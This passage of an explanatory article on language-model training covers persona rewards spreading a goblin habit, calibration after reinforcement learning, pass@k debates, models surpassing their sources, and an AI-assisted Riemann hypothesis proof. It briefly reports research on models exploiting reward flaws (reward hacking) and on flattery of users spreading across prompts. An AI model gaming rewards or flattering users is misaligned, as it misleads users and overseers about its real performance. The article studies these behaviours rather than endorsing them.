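OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The optimum applies to each prompt separately, so a perfectly flexible model would have changed only its Nerdy answers. But a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The rates themselves could still differ greatly. For example, they might have doubled from 8% to 16% with the prompt and from 0.1% to 0.2% without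 it.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through supervised fine-tuning:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain goblins.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers include some of those answers in a fine-tuning set.
5. Fine-tuning on them makes the model still more likely to mention goblins.

At the fourth step, outputs shaped by the reward become part of the training data. A later model can then match the mean of its fine-tuning data and still mention goblins far more often than people do. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The model also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, but most of its mentions of frogs were relevant to the conversation.

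OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI also added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding assistant. Willison (2026) quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals", unless they are clearly relevant.

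The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training is circumstantial, since OpenAI did not report training a second model without that reward. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in a controlled experiment, though with supervised fine-tuning instead of rewards. They fine-tuned each model with one of 15 system prompts on answers that always contained "goblin", then tested it with other prompts. Models trained with "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins under many other prompts, while models trained with some of the more distinctive prompts mostly did so only under their training prompt.

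The team repeated the experiment with three other behaviours, including flattery of the user. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal state from its state with no system prompt. The further a prompt moved the state, the less the new behaviour spread. The correlation averaged 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. Rewarding a verbal habit in a playful persona that stays close to the default assistant may therefore be risky.

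They also tested a remedy, an extra KL penalty that keeps a model's behaviour under a reference prompt close to what it was before training. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty cut the rate at which the model exploited flaws in the reward from between 42% and 55% of cases to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model still improved at the task.

### Calibration after reinforcement learning

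GPT-4 is the best-known early example of calibration getting worse. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but much less closely afterwards. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, describe overconfidence as the main calibration failure in models trained on preferences. They studied four open models, from the Llama, Vicuna, Olmo 2 and Mistral families, but chose them because they were poorly calibrated, so the sample cannot show how common the problem is. Nakkiran and colleagues provide better evidence on that, with a much larger set of evaluations in which many post-trained models were overconfident.

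The tilting formula predicts overconfidence. Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of questions on which answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A calibrated base model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%. If a right answer gets a reward of 1, A's average reward is 0.7 and B's is 0.3. At a β of 0.1, the optimum gives A a probability of 99%, although A is right only 70% of the time. Typicality bias has a similar effect even without a reward for being right. If it squares the base probabilities, A's probability rises to 84% after renormalization.

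A model that always gives its best guess is doing what training rewards, and it answers more questions correctly than one that gives A only 70% of the time. But its probabilities no longer measure how likely it is to be right.

Scoring can also make a model less likely to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain, and developers who optimise for these benchmarks will favour guessing. They recommend changing how existing benchmarks score such answers. If a wrong answer lost a point, for example, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

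Developers can correct a trained model's overconfidence by raising the temperature until its probabilities match its accuracy on a set of test questions. Jin and colleagues object that a temperature fitted to one set of questions often fails on another. They instead adjust the model itself, making its predictions as uncertain as possible without worsening its fit to the training answers. They report good calibration on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with the clearest advantage on subjects outside the training data.

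### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether training on checkable answers teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt, and training raises that chance to 90% for the first problem but lowers it to zero for the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% on average and the base model 10%. With 64 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only the first.

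*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) started the current debate by reporting this pattern across several model families, tests and training algorithms. Trained models did better with few attempts, but base models often matched or overtook them with many. In November 2026, *What Broke & Why* reported the same reversal in a small test with Qwen3-14B, where the base model was ahead at 64 attempts.

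At the optimum, rewarding right answers raises the total probability of a right answer on every problem that the reference model can solve at all, so pass@k should rise for every k. The optimum therefore does not explain why a trained model would fall behind. At a β of 0.1, a problem that the reference model solves once in 1,000 attempts would become one that it solves 96% of the time. Real training cannot easily reach this optimum, because a group of 16 attempts at that problem has only a 1.6% chance of including a right answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training gets no signal from the problems that would require new reasoning. Training also keeps adjusting parameters to suit the problems that the model does solve, which can make rare solutions to other problems even rarer.

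"Sharpening", the common name for the view that training adds nothing new, covers two claims. One is that training works like a low temperature, favouring outputs that were already likely under the base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy at one attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then sampled from the base model in a way that approximates raising the probability of each whole solution to the fourth power. This did not consistently improve accuracy on AIME. On an easier test, it added 2.4 points for this model, compared with 13.3 for reinforcement learning. The approximation may have been poor for long solutions, which more often ended in repetition, but the result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning is merely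 a lower temperature.

Training had changed surprisingly few token choices. The base model wrote each solution, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the trained model's choice was used. This replaced only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% on its own. The mixed procedure also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

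The other claim is that training can only favour solutions the base model already produces at a reasonable rate. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a supporting proof that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already covers the desired answers well.

Long solutions complicate the claim because a model can combine steps it already knows. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem about 35% of the time, although it has learned no new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument and counts the result as a new ability. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by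 Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned individual functions, such as f and g, without seeing them combined as f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings.

*Primitives and Paths* also describes Qin and colleagues' finding that, in mathematics, training mainly made models better at carrying out solutions they could already plan. Weak planning limited their performance on less familiar problems.

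Some of the strongest evidence that training can add new ability comes from tasks in which a model searches for information over many steps. *KARL* (2026) reports that after three rounds of training, a model's best result in two attempts was better than the base model's best in 16. If training had only made the base model more consistent, the trained model's advantage should have shrunk as the number of attempts rose. But some mathematics tests use 256 attempts, and the base model might have caught up with more than 16.

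*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined models' internal features during training and found 13 linked to reasoning that were undetectable early on and clearly active by the end. The paper concludes that training created these features, but they could have been present at the start and too weak to detect.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the base model could in principle produce any solution, and whether a solution counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model gets. For standard training on mathematics problems, most of the evidence suggests that training makes the model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve with enough attempts. The case for new abilities is stronger when the model can practise the parts of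 a task separately and is then rewarded for combining them.

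## Whether a model can do better than its sources

The popular argument that language models can only produce average work has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model learns from text that people wrote.
2. It reproduces the average of that text.
3. Therefore, its work is average.

The first premise is mostly true of pre-training, although developers also train models on synthetic text and with rewards. The second is roughly true of base models if "average" means the mean of a common statistic. For chat assistants, "the most common answer" is often a better description. The conclusion uses "average" to mean mediocre, but output that is average in either of the other senses need not be mediocre.

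The most common choice can be much better than average work. If every writer misspells 1% of words, but different writers misspell different ones, the most common spelling of each word is the correct one. A model that always used the most common spelling would then spell better than every writer it learned from. In other tasks, the most common choice is poor. For example, the most common way to open a love story is probably a cliché.

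The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known version of the argument in "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", an August 2024 essay in *The New Yorker*. Still Water's *Why your AI outputs feel “average”* quotes his claim that language models "take an average of the choices that other writers have made". According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Sorry Ted Chiang, humans aren't very original either*, Chiang thinks a model must either produce bland averages or mimic existing work. Choices such as where to set a story have no mean, so his claim makes most sense if "average" refers to the most common choice.

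Still Water defends Chiang on technical grounds. Models represent words as vectors (lists of numbers) and combine them in weighted sums. The essay argues that a weighted sum is equivalent to an average, so language models are averaging machines. But averaging vectors inside a model differs from averaging the documents it trained on, and it implies nothing about the quality of the result. The essay also describes a model as choosing the word nearest the average position of the words in a question. A simple average would be the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", but a language model can continue them differently. The essay also says that the results "can seem well above average".

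Chiang's main objection concerns intention and does not depend on averaging. He told Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, that art is a concentrated form of intention, and that generative AI dilutes intention by turning small inputs into big outputs. He imagines a machine that makes a moving picture at every press of a button, and argues that people would come to see the pictures as disposable. If the value of a work depends on who made its choices and why, no statistic computed from the text can measure it. Because this argument is about what counts as art, a model could write excellent prose without refuting it.

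The Intrinsic Perspective replies that nearly all human work is a remix too. It puts the average essay at 99.9% unoriginal and a good writer's at perhaps 90%, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. This argument is a reason to expect less originality from people, but it does not show that a model can do better than they do.

### Why an exact imitator cannot beat its best source

One version of "average in, average out" is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, say that a model transcends its sources if it scores higher than the best of the experts who produced its training data. They consider k experts who all answer the same kinds of question equally often. Write f_i(y|x) for the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, log loss is lowest when the model's probability for each answer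 is the experts' average:

m(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

Each answer has a fixed score, so averaging the experts' probabilities also averages their expected scores:

model's score = (1/k) Σ (score of expert i) ≤ score of the best expert

This is the paper's Proposition 1. If three chess players find the best move in 50%, 60% and 70% of positions, a model that imitates all three perfectly finds it in 60%, so it beats the weakest player but cannot beat the strongest.

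The proof assumes that the model samples at temperature 1 and that every expert contributes equally to every kind of question. If either assumption fails, the model can do better than its best source.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

Consider a position with one good move and two tempting mistakes. Two players each find the good move 40% of the time, but they tend to make different mistakes:

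| | Good move | First mistake | Second mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Player B | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Model of both, temperature 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Model of both, temperature 0.5 | 47% | 26% | 26% |
| Model of both, greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Both players usually choose a bad move, but the good move is the most common choice when their moves are combined. Greedy decoding always picks it, as in a vote where the winner needs more votes than any other move but not a majority.

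The same reasoning applies to a single expert whose errors are random. Suppose a player picks one of 20 legal moves at random 90% of the time and plays the best move otherwise. The best move then has a probability of 14.5%, and every other move has 4.5%. A model that learned these probabilities and always chose the most likely move would play the best move every time.

Errors that many people share have the opposite effect. If a model gives the right move a probability of 60%, greedy decoding plays it every time. But if the model gives 55% to a common mistake and 45% to the right move, greedy decoding makes the mistake every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would play the right move 45% of the time. In a game with only these two kinds of position, greedy decoding finds more right moves than sampling only if more than about 53% of the positions are of the first kind.

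Zhang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding beats the best expert exactly when every sufficiently low temperature does. Their temperature formula divides each probability by the temperature and then takes the exponential, whereas the standard formula does this to the model's token scores (logits). At temperature 1, their formula would change the colour corpus's 60/30/10 split to 43% red, 32% blue and 26% green, while the standard formula would leave it unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, both formulas approach always picking the most likely answer, so the proofs hold for either. In the paper's experiments, temperature 1 means the model's original distribution, which fits the standard formula.

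### Chess models that outplayed their sources

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on records of human games from Lichess, a free chess website. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the text of the records one character at a time. The records gave the moves and the result but not the players' ratings, and the models were not given the rules or the board positions.

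Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached ratings of about 1500. The 1000 model's rating was about 500 points above the best players in its data, which implies that it would win about 95% of the points in games against them. As the theory predicts, the models surpassed their sources only at low temperatures.

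Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. The researchers used Stockfish to estimate the 1000 model's chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points on average and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose only from 23% to 30%. The model therefore seems to have improved more by avoiding blunders than by finding the best moves.

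The 1500 model did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was not varied enough. They think a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 in the same way. They found that the entropy of players' moves in common positions fell as the rating limit rose, which fits this explanation. But three data sets are too few to establish the cause, and the entropy measure left out most of the middle game, where positions rarely recur. Both successful models stopped at about 1500, so another possible explanation is that small models playing without a board cannot get much further.

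Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, but that experiment did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could. Some of the sources might have played each move chosen by the vote, even if the game as a whole is new.

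### Combining what different sources know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call removing errors by voting "skill denoising" and describe two other ways an imitator can beat its sources. They tested all three on facts about a fictional world, such as where a person was born, so that the models could not have learned the answers beforehand. The training paragraphs came from simulated experts, each of which had some of the facts right and others wrong.

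In the denoising experiment, 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, but at temperature 1 it was about as accurate as a single expert. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

"Skill selection" relies on people writing more about subjects they know, so it doesn't need a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's. On an equal mix of questions, each scores 70%. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time. This does not contradict Proposition 1, because the two sources contribute unequally to each question.

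For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model at temperature 1 can beat both only if

average of [(a's score − b's score) × (a's share of the text − b's share)] > 0

where the average is over the test questions. The better expert on a question must therefore tend to be the one who writes more about it. In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subjects, and each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. The condition can fail on the real web, where people with strong but mistaken views may write more than specialists do.

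A prompt can select for quality as well as subject. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier system, Decision Transformer, that learned from examples labelled with how well each one performed. When users asked for better performance than any in its data, it could outperform the best example.

"Skill generalisation" covers questions that none of the sources could answer alone. If one expert knows which country a person was born in and another knows that country's capital, a model that learned from both might name the capital of the person's country of birth. Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on single facts, plus 80,000 two-step facts that were each known to a single expert. They then asked it two-step questions that required facts from two experts.

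The model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. It recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so the difficulty lay in combining them. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to more than 60%. Writing out the step splits the question into two parts, each answerable by one of the experts.

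These experiments show that an imitator can combine knowledge from different sources when no single source has all of it. The combination is very simple, a chain of two known facts, and the experiments do not cover what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery.

### Searching for answers that software can check

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, but a checking program can find a right answer that is rare. If a model produces a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one. A majority vote would discard that proof if some mistaken argument came up more often. If each attempt scores 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, the mean score is 0.001 across all attempts but 1 across those that pass the check. Users who see only the checked attempts can therefore get much better output than the model typically produces.

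Reward training goes further by making successful attempts more likely in future, although researchers disagree about how much new ability it adds. A chess program can learn without human examples because the rules determine who has won. Zhang and colleagues note that AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, far surpassed earlier champion programs. Because it used no human games, its skill was not an average of human play.

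### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It implies that the number of primes up to n differs from a known estimate by not much more than √n.

The proof is 17 million lines long and uses Lean, a language in which software can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed four things:

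1. The statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate checks on all 175,187 files, which also finished without errors.

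No published proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for Claude to copy, so the mean of "proves the Riemann hypothesis" across its training documents was zero. The proof therefore cannot be the average, the most common or even the best of those documents. If a model could do no better than the average of its corpus, this result would have been impossible, unless all the ideas came from Alpöge.

In a letter that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he chose the two ideas to combine and guided the work to the right setting, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with dozens of surprising steps, including the choice of a crucial quantity in the argument. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the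 proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Even if Marcus is right, a model that could produce only average mathematics would not have made the contribution Alpöge describes.

The proof also builds on existing work. Alpöge calls it a descendant of the mathematician Stepanov's argument for a related but easier problem. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Connecting known ideas resembles skill generalisation, though on a far larger scale than in the two-step questions. We cannot tell from the finished proof how much of Claude's ability came from pre-training, from rewards or from repeated attempts.

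Automatic checking was probably important. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, on the day of the announcement, that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one had failed. Models can therefore produce both outstanding and mistaken mathematics, and a reliable checker lets people discard the mistakes.

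### Weaknesses that a checker does not catch

A proof can be correct without being well written. Alpöge released no readable account of the full argument. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, then said that this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000. He also expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. By 25 November, there was a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that version too.

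The mathematician Maksym Radziwill told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that mathematics is really about the question "why?", which the proof leaves unanswered. Lean checks whether each step follows from earlier ones, so a proof can pass without being short or explaining anything. Rubinstein has been using Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide for human readers. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 unproved assumptions.

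Williams speculates that skill at abstract problems may not extend much beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis but struggle to plan a wedding. There is firmer evidence that models' open-ended writing lacks variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training made the Olmo 3 models' stories much less varied, although an AI judge preferred these stories to the base model's.

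Those two results are compatible because a story can be good on its own even if it closely resembles the others in a set. Suppose human stories score 5 out of 10 on average and have many different plots, while a model's stories all score 7 and share one plot. Each of the model's stories is better than the average human story, but a thousand of them would be tedious to read. The Olmo 3 comparison does not show that the stories were better than human ones, because it compared them only with a base model's.

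Chiang's complaint about blandness may therefore be accurate for much of what assistants write, even though averaging does not make blandness inevitable. Fine-tuning on survey answers restored human levels of variety, so generative models do not have to produce uniform output. But no program can certify that a story is original, and the training and sampling methods that remove uncommon mistakes in chess can also remove unusual choices in fiction that a reader would have enjoyed.
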